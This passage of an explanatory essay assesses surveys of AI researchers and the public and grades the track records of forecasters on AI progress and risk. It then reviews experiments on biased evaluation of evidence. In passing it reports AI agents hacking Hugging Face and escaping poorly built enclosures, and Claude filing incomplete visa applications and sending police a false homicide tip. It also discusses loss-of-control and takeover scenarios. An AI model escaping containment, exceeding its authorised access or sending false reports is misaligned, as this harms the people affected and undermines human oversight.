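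The London survey also found that 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks, according to Tech Brew (2025). A larger share of the British public, 28%, saw more risks in a government survey. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, expected both high risks and high benefits.

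### Scaling and unfamiliar concepts

In March 2025 the society that had convened the skeptical panel of 2009 published another presidential panel report, on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). In the accompanying survey of 475 people, 76% agreed with scaling skeptics that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence (van der Weij; O'Donovan and colleagues). About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 19% worked for companies, and, according to The Decoder, 53% were in North America.

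The question covered all current approaches, so it was broader than the usual claim about language models, but it did not cover future methods. A researcher could expect today's methods to fall short and still think that somebody will find better ones within ten years. The 76% figure therefore does not show that respondents think general intelligence is far away or would be safe. In the same survey, 77% prioritized systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over the direct pursuit of general intelligence, a position that both an ethics critic and an AI risk advocate could endorse.

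For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Field asked respondents how far they agreed with each of a list of objections drawn from interviews with researchers.

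| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% |
| General intelligence is too far away to worry about | 42% |
| We can always turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing methods can produce general intelligence | 27% |
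| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. Someone tallying the two sides could count these people on either one.

Field found that respondents fell into two clusters. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Across the whole sample, 63% knew no more than the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad disputes, while 21% knew the concept well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which does not match his results.) A third knew no more than the name of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue human values and interests.

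He suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Some evidence supports this. Among people who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, which means one would account for about 5% of the variation in the other.

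The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field randomly assigned respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and it barely changed their views. A five-minute reading is a weak test of what a course might do, but the result does not support his explanation. The more worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a skeptic could argue, with about as much evidence, that learning some engineering would make them less worried.

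The sample is small, and Field recruited most of its safety researchers from the fellowship that funded the study. Safety researchers made up 9% of respondents, or about ten people, so his averages for them are very rough.

### What the public and other experts want

SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity and 63% thought it would probably escape human control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. Adelstein may have been right that most people worry mainly about nearer problems, but a majority also say AI is at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity when a pollster asks, and it is hard to know how seriously they mean it.

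Questions about policy are easier to interpret. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll, published in October 2026, in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about 8 in 10 thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China. The public evidently does not share the ethics critics' view that the first two concerns compete. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped.

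Experts also lean toward caution. Pew's survey of 1,013 AI experts, summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, found that they shared the public's desire for more regulation, though they were much more optimistic than the public about the technology. Most of the 350 experts surveyed by the think tank CFR thought AI governance was failing. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

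*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk over three rounds. For 18 of them, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% if nothing changed. Either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses could count as a catastrophe. A bad enough cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anybody, so these estimates are a poor basis for arguments about extinction. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%. They included dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, which risk advocates stress, and inequality and environmental harm, which ethics critics stress.

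### Majorities for everyone

Each camp can find a question on which most people agree with it, and another on which few do.

| Camp | A majority position | A minority position |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk advocates | Over half of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar (AI Impacts) | 3% of researchers named existential risk as their top worry (O’Donovan and colleagues) |
| AI ethics critics | A large majority of researchers worried that AI's harms would fall unequally (O’Donovan and colleagues) | 4.5% of researchers named bias as their top worry (Karanam) |
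| Accelerationists | 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks (Tech Brew) | 8% of Americans thought AI was developing too slowly (Fortune) |
| Scaling skeptics | 76% of respondents thought scaling current approaches unlikely to produce general intelligence (AAAI) | 42% of experts thought general intelligence too far away to worry about (Field) |

One person could hold all four majority positions. AI Impacts found that 68% of its 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone with these views might feel outnumbered among both accelerationists and safety researchers.

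### What a count of builders is worth

Most of these respondents are experts in building AI, so they are well placed to judge whether a method is reaching its limits, but less well placed to judge what happens to society when it works. Similarly, an engineer who designed car engines in 1920 knew a lot about fuel consumption but was not especially qualified to predict how cars would change where families lived. The effects of AI depend partly on technical facts that researchers know best, such as whether anyone can check a system's goals, and partly on how companies, governments and criminals behave.

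Grace accepts much of this. She says individual researchers' predictions vary so widely that most must be quite inaccurate, and that nobody should treat them as reliable forecasts. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully before giving a number. The survey takes about 15 minutes, which is hardly enough time to do so.

Averaging many rough guesses helps only if the errors are at least partly independent. Statisticians can calculate how many fully independent guesses a group is worth:

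n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. The 1,580 respondents would count as 1,580 independent guesses if r were 0, but as only about 10 if r were 0.1, a modest value chosen for illustration. Some correlation is likely, because researchers read the same papers, use the same models and see the same headlines. This is a milder form of Goldman's point about the guru's disciples, and it weakens the evidence from the AAAI majority against scaling as much as the evidence from AI Impacts' majority on extinction.

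Surveys are much better at testing claims about what experts believe. Grace says people used to assume that nobody who worked in AI was worried about extinction, and that her results disprove this. She is right, even after Christiano's harsh correction. The surveys also count against Yampolskiy's "scientific consensus on AI risk", since nearly half of the 2024 respondents gave less than a 10% chance and many in Field's sample thought the risks were overstated.

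Public polls should hardly move anyone's estimate of whether AI will destroy humanity, since even a majority of 53 percent of Americans has no special knowledge of the subject. But polls are useful on whether to accept a given risk in return for faster progress. That is partly a question of values, on which an AI researcher's vote counts no more than a truck driver's. Accelerationists are a small minority on that question, so they would need to persuade voters as well as experts.

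## Scaling skeptics and the record of predictions on both sides

Most respondents to the AAAI survey agreed with the scaling skeptics in 2025. The best-known skeptics also say that they made predictions, that powerful people mocked them, and that events then proved them right, which no survey can settle. The mockery is weak evidence by itself, but confirmed predictions would be much stronger, so it matters which ones came true.

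### Gary Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wrote in "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (*Nautilus*, March 2022) that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". Deep learning, the method behind all of today's language models, trains large neural networks on examples. Two years earlier, researchers at OpenAI had found that language models improved steadily as they grew and learned from more data. Marcus objected that the models were getting better at predicting words, which is not the same as understanding them. He also pointed out that the trend was only an observation and might stop.

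As a remedy, he proposed combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, in which a program follows explicit rules, as in algebra, that work on any input. As evidence he cited a 2021 competition to play the dungeon game NetHack, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by a score of 3 to 1. He wrote that any such upset is "a sign to reconsider."

In a Fortune (2025) essay, Marcus quoted mockery from Yann LeCun, who had joked that cars with AI assistance weren't hitting walls either, and Sam Altman, who had asked for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Marcus argued that the industry had since quietly come around to his view, and that groupthink isn't always correct. That August, after OpenAI's disappointing launch of GPT-5, Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *‘It’s almost tragic’* that the backlash against AI was validating Marcus.

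In November 2026, Marcus recalled in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026) that he had been warning since 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud. Three days later, in *Game over, man* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the bubble seemed finally to have popped.

Marcus has made claims about what AI can do, how reliable it is and whether it will be profitable. These claims need separate grades, because a very capable system can still be unreliable and unprofitable.

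### What the models can do

The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. The longest horizon was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

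AI also solved several famous mathematics problems in 2026. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) lists an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, which AI disproved in May, and the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, whose solution OpenAI announced in September. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Anthropic's Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that dates from 1859. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Lean community has since verified it.

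Aaronson's title makes fun of Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors, who in 2021 called language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat text without understanding it. Marcus quoted the phrase with approval in 2022. A machine that only repeated its training text could not have found a new proof, however understanding is defined.

Marcus's suggestion that deep learning was near its limits was wrong, at least for tasks with checkable answers. The first counterexample was GPT-4, a large improvement on GPT-3. A reader of Marcus's blog pointed out that OpenAI released it about a year after his essay appeared.

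Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave reasons not to generalize from it. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had formalized by hand, and nothing like that exists for medicine or business. Marcus compared the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which astonished people but led to little outside chess.

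Part of this defense is good. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and METR's report supports that prediction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks that required judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

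Marcus can also claim some credit for the hybrid idea, since Lean is a symbolic system. But Lean mainly rejects faulty steps. Claude and Alpöge had to come up with sound ones, and in 2022 Marcus doubted that neural networks could reason even about something as simple as fruit juice.

The Deep Blue comparison is less convincing, because Deep Blue could not help design its successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Some evidence that this has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI speeds up the company's own research. As summarized in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast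 as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Marcus's narrower claim, that making models larger is not enough by itself, is much less dramatic than the claim of a wall, but it may still be right. Companies have also relied on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. No leading company has only made its models larger, so nobody has really tested the claim.

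### How often they get it right

Marcus's predictions about reliability have held up better. In 2022 he reported that GPT-3, given a story about a thirsty person who had mixed grape juice into cranberry juice, continued it with the person drinking the mixture and dying. Models no longer make that mistake, but a model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half the tasks of that length. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which collects evidence on public AI forecasts, noted in October that Claude had submitted incomplete visa applications on a real government website and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. It also cited a study in which coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review all the code.

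"Unreliable" doesn't specify how many errors count. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lists Marcus's prediction that pure language models will still make stupid errors in 2029, though other designs may do better. People make stupid errors too. If one bad answer in a million would count, the prediction can hardly fail, so it deserves less credit than a forecast that names a task and an error rate.

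Some of his remarks aren't predictions, so they can't turn out false. On November 13, for example, he wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused that week's large Microsoft outage. Microsoft says AI did not cause it, according to the Associated Press, but he had not claimed that it did.

### Whether it pays

In 2023 Marcus warned that AI companies would all use similar methods, that OpenAI would lose its lead, and that price wars would make profits hard to earn. This was a good forecast. OpenAI has close rivals, and Anthropic went from an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third.

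But Anthropic's sales are too large for a dud. Its revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion a quarter in one year, Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and its operating loss was only about 3% of revenue. The company has also committed to about $895 billion in future spending, roughly 13 years of revenue at the current rate. If growth stopped, Marcus would look prescient, but two more doublings of revenue would make the commitments look manageable.

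His timing has been worse, as he partly admits. He wrote that inflated valuations had lasted "a *lot* longer" than he expected. When he announced in November that the bubble seemed to have popped, he could point to Oracle, whose shares had fallen about 61% since he called its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble" in September 2025. He also wrote that Anthropic, which had hoped to go public at a valuation of $2 trillion, would be lucky to get $1.5 trillion.

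The offer price valued the company at almost exactly $1.5 trillion. The shares rose 17% on the first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and by December 4 stood about 45% above it, according to Fortune. That works out to a valuation of nearly $2.2 trillion. Three weeks of trading is too little to show whether there is a bubble, and a skeptic who predicted a crash without giving a date could cite any later fall as confirmation.

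### Public bets

Bets are easier to grade because both sides have to agree on terms. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022), Marcus and the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa offered to bet against Musk's forecast that general intelligence would arrive by 2029. Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against that too, in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, and an investor raised the proposed stake to $10 million. Musk accepted neither offer. Marcus would have won the second bet, since at the end of 2025 the best model METR had measured completed half of the software tasks that take a person about five hours.

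Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did accept a bet. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage), dated December 30, 2024, they listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel they both accept:

- Follow a new film, knowing when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters
- Do the same for a new novel
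- Write engaging obituaries without inventing facts
- Master the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- Write a Pulitzer-caliber book with little or no human help
- Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay with little or no human help
- Make a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery with little or no human help
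- Translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check

Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. If p is the chance that AI succeeds, Brundage breaks even when

p × $2,000 = (1 − p) × $20,000

which gives p ≈ 91%. Marcus would come out ahead on average at any chance below that, so his acceptance says little about how confident he was. The two men warned readers about exactly this. They also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner really gains only the right to choose the other's charity. In January 2025 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

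The bet has a year to run. Even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, Brundage will lose unless it also manages the book, the screenplay or the discovery. One reader told Marcus he had got a good deal, because those three go beyond what most people mean by general intelligence. The Riemann proof might have counted as the discovery, but Alpöge guided the work for months, which is hard to call little or no human involvement, and the judges would have to decide whether a theorem is a scientific discovery. The proof does suggest that the last task is within reach, though a later clarification requires success on 20 papers out of 20.

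### Yann LeCun on both sides of the majority

Yann LeCun mocked Marcus in 2022 but now agrees with him about language models. He has been an outsider for much longer than Marcus. *He's Been Right About AI for 40 Years* (2025), a Wall Street Journal profile, reports that he struggled to find an adviser for his doctoral thesis in the 1980s because, as he recalled, nobody else was studying machine learning. It also describes him as the odd man out at Meta, where he was chief AI scientist. According to TIME's *Yann LeCun*, people mocked his ideas about neural networks for decades before those ideas became the basis of modern AI.

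He has presented his view on extinction as the majority view. In October 2023 he told the physicist Max Tegmark on X that very few of their academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios. He was exaggerating if he meant that few took them seriously, since over a third of the researchers in that year's AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of something similarly bad. He speaks as a dissenter on language models. The Decoder reported that he complained that Meta's new recruits were "completely LLM-pilled" and said he would not change his mind "because some dude thinks I'm wrong. I'm not wrong." The two positions are compatible, but a listener shouldn't credit him both for having many colleagues on his side about extinction and for having the courage to stand alone on language models.

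LeCun left Meta to start AMI Labs, which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The company builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the physical world behaves by observing it, as a small child does. Its investors will do well if language models turn out to be a dead end, so LeCun now has a financial stake in that forecast. But he already held the view at Meta, where it made him unpopular.

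His predictions have a mixed record. He was right about neural networks in the 1980s, which was a major success. In January 2022, however, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, even if it were a "GPT-5000". Language models could answer such questions within about a year. He could reply that describing a moving object is different from understanding one, but that was not his prediction. A podcast description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says he expects the industry to recognize the need for a different approach by early 2027. As of December 2026, the leading companies are still building on language models.

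LeCun's calm about AI risk doesn't depend entirely on that forecast. When OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, he blamed people. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents had done what their operators asked, but that their enclosures were "leaky and horribly designed". This explanation can be tested, since he will have been right about these incidents if the escapes stop once companies build much better enclosures, and wrong if they continue. In the same interview he called Dario Amodei "deluded" and dwelt on the Amodei family's ties to effective altruism, but neither is evidence about how well enclosures can be built.

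### The advocates' predictions

People who warn about AI risk have also made bad forecasts. Marcus opened his 2022 essay with one by Geoffrey Hinton, who told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. By 2022, Marcus wrote, AI had not replaced a single radiologist. Hinton made this forecast before he became known for warning about AI, and it was not a prediction of danger, but it does count against his judgment about timing. So does his later belief that human-level AI was decades away, which he abandoned in 2023 as too cautious. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 also belongs in this side's record, because he has been warning about AI since 2014.

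Yudkowsky was wrong about how AI would be built. In the early 2000s he expected a small team to write the code of a "seed AI" that would then improve itself, and his institute hoped to be that team. He dismissed people who thought that large neural networks would become intelligent because they resembled brains. After GPT-4 came out, he told Fridman that stacking more layers had taken it further than he expected. So he and Marcus both underestimated for years what larger neural networks could do.

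The early warnings about AI risk were partly about programmers writing down the wrong goal. Advocates now worry that training will produce goals nobody wrote down. They may have found that their conclusion holds for both kinds of AI, or they may have kept the conclusion and looked for a new reason. Outsiders have to examine the new argument to tell which, because checking whether AI became powerful won't show them.

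The best-known recent forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three others published in April 2025. AI takes over coding and then AI research in 2027, and one of the scenario's two endings is human extinction. In December 2025 the forecasters delayed their estimate for fully automated coding by about three years, but in November 2026 they shifted back toward earlier dates. All the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow its development. Mowshowitz interprets METR's figures as showing AI progress several months ahead of the original scenario.

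Good forecasters change their forecasts when the evidence changes. But a forecast that moves by years in each direction within twenty months is too imprecise to support detailed plans, and the forecasters can't claim credit for every version. If the scenario's events happen in 2027, the credit should go to the April 2025 version rather than the December revision.

Ajeya Cotra of METR graded her own forecast, which few people do. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. Within weeks, a new model reached an estimated 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original guess. The comparison is imperfect because METR had changed the tasks, but her forecast looks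 more accurate than she judged it to be.

Nearly everyone underestimated AI in mathematics. Yudkowsky says that a week before Alpöge's announcement, forecasters expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. Aaronson recalls that a dinner guest asked him the evening before the news whether a proof was still several years away, and that he told the guest not to be so sure.

### The forecasting tournament

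Collections of famous hits and misses are easy to slant. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this by asking many people the same questions in advance. From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, it ran a tournament with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and 80 were mostly experts on particular dangers. They debated in teams, and the organizers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median estimates for AI were far apart:

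| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Months of debate barely changed either group's views. The experts knew more about AI, but some had probably chosen the field because they were worried. The superforecasters had better forecasting records, though on questions that were settled within a year or two, such as elections and wars.

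In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four measures of AI progress, including that one, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

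The Olympiad result therefore favors the experts' view of AI progress by a likelihood ratio of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. A reader who trusted the superforecasters on AI because of their general record should now trust them somewhat less on it. But the institute found no clear relationship between how accurate individuals' short-term forecasts were and how much they worried about extinction.

### From capability to takeover

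A forecast of AI takeover has at least two parts: that very capable AI will arrive, and that people will lose control of it if it does. The chances below are invented.

| | Very capable AI arrives by 2040 | People lose control if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptic | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

Suppose such an AI arrives in 2030. The advocate was right about capability and the skeptic was badly wrong. But the advocate should now give a 25% chance of losing control and the skeptic 2%, so they still disagree by a factor of more than twelve. The AI's arrival did not test their estimates in the second column. Similarly, someone who predicted in 1935 that physicists would split the atom did not show that a nuclear war would follow.

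The skeptic still has to revise the estimate, though. It rises fivefold, from 0.4% to 2%, because the lower figure relied partly on the machine not existing. People who said that general intelligence was too far away to worry about have the most to reconsider. A skeptic such as David Thorstad, who doubts that capable systems would seek power over everyone, has much less to reconsider, since his argument was about the second column.

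Marcus doubts scaling but also worries about AI risk, so doubt about scaling shouldn't automatically be counted as support for carrying on with AI development. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, Marcus (2026) wrote that his p(doom) was low and his "p(dystopia)" high. He thinks people are too spread out, too varied and too resilient for machines to kill them all. A more capable machine would be harder to resist, so his mistake about capability should lower his confidence in this view, but it doesn't refute it. He also fears that companies are giving unreliable systems too much power, which could lead to engineered diseases or attacks on infrastructure. The day after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he therefore called for a pause in building AI that people can't trust.

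Time alone will not settle the matter soon either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Suppose he means exactly 10% and LeCun means practically zero. If everyone is alive in 2036, the likelihood ratio will favor LeCun by only about 1.1, because he gave that outcome a probability of nearly 100% and Hubinger gave it 90%. Against an advocate who was 99% sure of doom by then, the ratio would be about 100.

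That is why intermediate predictions are useful even when they fail. In July 2026 Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk and disagrees with Marcus about where AI is heading, praised him for making predictions that events could prove false. Miles could credit Marcus for this without thinking the predictions were good, and the same predictions allowed critics to catch Marcus's mistakes.

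## Experiments on whether people apply one standard to both sides

People who grade predictions can still be stricter with one side than the other. Asking them whether they are fair reveals little, because most will say they are. Psychologists instead show different people the same material with the conclusion reversed. If readers rate the same methods as good when they like a study's result and poor when they don't, they are probably using two standards.

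Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, used this design to study whom people accept as an expert. About 1,500 American adults read about invented scientists with impressive academic credentials who had written about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. Some read that the scientist thought the risk was high, and others that the same scientist thought it was low. When he warned about climate change, 88% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23% of people with hierarchical and individualistic values. When he played down the danger, the second group trusted him more than the first did.

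This is a problem for anyone who judges AI risk by counting the experts on each side. If people decide who is an expert partly by what that person concludes, they will find that most experts agree with them, and may then treat the agreement as evidence. For example, an advocate could leave out LeCun because he has a company to promote, and a skeptic could leave out Hinton because he has no training in safety.

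People also judge research methods by whether the results support their views. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) describes a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues with 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read two invented studies of whether executions deter murder, one comparing different states and the other comparing the same states before and after they adopted the penalty. The researchers varied which method produced which result. Students preferred whichever study agreed with them. One supporter praised the careful choice of states when the comparison between states showed deterrence, while another supporter found "too many flaws" in the choice when it didn't.

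### Scientists judging other scientists

Students may know too little about research to judge it well, but Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested professionals. He sent a short manuscript to 75 referees of a journal on behavior modification, which uses rewards to change how people act. Critics of the approach were arguing that children who get prizes for solving puzzles may lose interest in puzzles when the prizes stop. The manuscript described an invented experiment on this question. Some referees saw a graph that favored rewards, and others saw the same graph with two labels swapped, so that rewards seemed to reduce the children's interest.

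Referees rated the methods on a scale from 0 to 6, giving them 4.2 on average when the result supported behavior modification and 2.4 when the result contradicted it. They usually recommended publication after moderate changes when the result was supportive, but wanted major changes or rejection when it was not.

Mahoney had also accidentally typed in the manuscript that eight children were divided into groups of three, which is impossible. Ten of the 14 referees who received the unwelcome result noticed a problem, but only 3 of the 12 who received the welcome result did.

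Such small groups give only a rough idea of how large the bias was. Mahoney also tried three other versions, and the methods ratings did not differ significantly across all five. The finding about methods therefore depends mainly on the comparison between welcome and unwelcome results, one of three he had planned. Referees who saw no results rated the methods 3.4, between the ratings from those who saw welcome results and those who saw unwelcome ones. There were too few referees in the no-results group to tell whether welcome results made referees too lenient, unwelcome results made them too strict, or both.

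In 1993 Koehler studied the dispute over extrasensory perception (ESP), in which, as with AI risk, many people doubted that the other side's subject was real. *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (Ersby, 2013) reports that he wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 skeptics of ESP, and that 38% of the parapsychologists and 30% of the skeptics replied. Each respondent judged an invented report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to sense a picture that someone in another room is looking at. Both groups rated the report more favorably when its result supported their own view.

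The skeptics showed the larger effect, so their scores may have depended more on the result, but the difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In their written comments, the skeptics were milder about a well-designed study than a poorly designed one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally.

Believers can be more biased than skeptics. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong* describes an experiment with 397 people who believed that violent video games cause harm and 265 who doubted it. Believers rated a study that found harm 1.50 points higher than one that found none, while skeptics rated the study that found none 0.79 points higher. The study's result accounted for 42% of the variation in ratings among believers and 17% among skeptics.

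Part of this difference may come from a general preference for positive results, meaning results that show an effect. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals each read one of two versions of the same trial. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference between treatments, and gave its methods lower scores. *Nudging accurate scientific communication* reports experiments in which people who thought a hypothesis equally likely to be true or false still preferred studies with positive results, and people who believed the hypothesis preferred them even more.

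Suppose believers in video game harm and skeptics of it were equally biased by their beliefs, at 1.15 points each, and both also gave positive results an extra 0.35 points. Believers would show a gap of 1.50 points and skeptics a gap of 0.80, almost exactly what the researchers observed. The same correction makes Koehler's skeptics look more biased, because a general preference for positive results should have raised their ratings of the positive ESP studies.

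In an experiment reported in *Scientists' Evaluations of Research*, medical faculty and research psychologists judged short descriptions of flawed studies. The descriptions were identical except that some concerned an important topic, such as heart disease, and others a minor one, such as heartburn. The scientists were more likely to overlook the flaws and recommend publication when the topic was important. Few topics are more important than human extinction, so readers may be too lenient with weak studies of AI risk. They could also be too lenient with weak studies of racial bias in AI, or of AI's power to cure diseases.

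### Whether one political side is more biased

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) combined the results of 51 experiments involving more than 18,000 American participants. In each experiment, liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical information that either helped or hurt their own side. In one, people liked the same welfare policy more when they read that their own party supported it.

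The average correlation between the information's political slant and people's judgments was 0.245, which corresponds to a difference of about half a standard deviation. If one person likes the conclusion and another dislikes it, the first will give the higher rating about 64% of the time, instead of 50%. The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, too small a gap to suggest a real difference.

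In *False Equivalence*, Baron and Jost (2019) objected that these experiments cannot show that the two sides are equally biased. Most of the researchers had chosen their topics for purposes other than comparing the sides, and Baron and Jost argued that these choices hid differences between them. For instance, a researcher who wants to demonstrate bias in general will look for a topic that provokes liberals and conservatives equally, and will then probably find roughly equal bias.

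Ditto (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, replied that the topics included abortion, gun control, immigration and global warming, which are central to American politics, and that researchers who were not comparing the two sides had little reason to favor one. These are good replies to the suggestion that someone rigged the comparison, but nobody can list all political topics and draw a fair sample from them. Ditto agrees that the result does not settle the matter.

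The meta-analysis is therefore good evidence that both liberals and conservatives are biased, and weaker evidence that they are equally biased. It cannot show whether AI risk advocates are more or less biased than skeptics, because those two groups differ in other ways than liberals and conservatives do.

### Seeing bias in other people

Ditto and colleagues also asked 951 visitors to a psychology website how well the word "biased" described the average Democrat and the average Republican. Democrats thought Republicans were much more biased, and Republicans thought the reverse. The meta-analysis suggests that each group was right that its opponents were biased but underestimated its own bias. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, the researchers suspect that people notice bias more easily in others.

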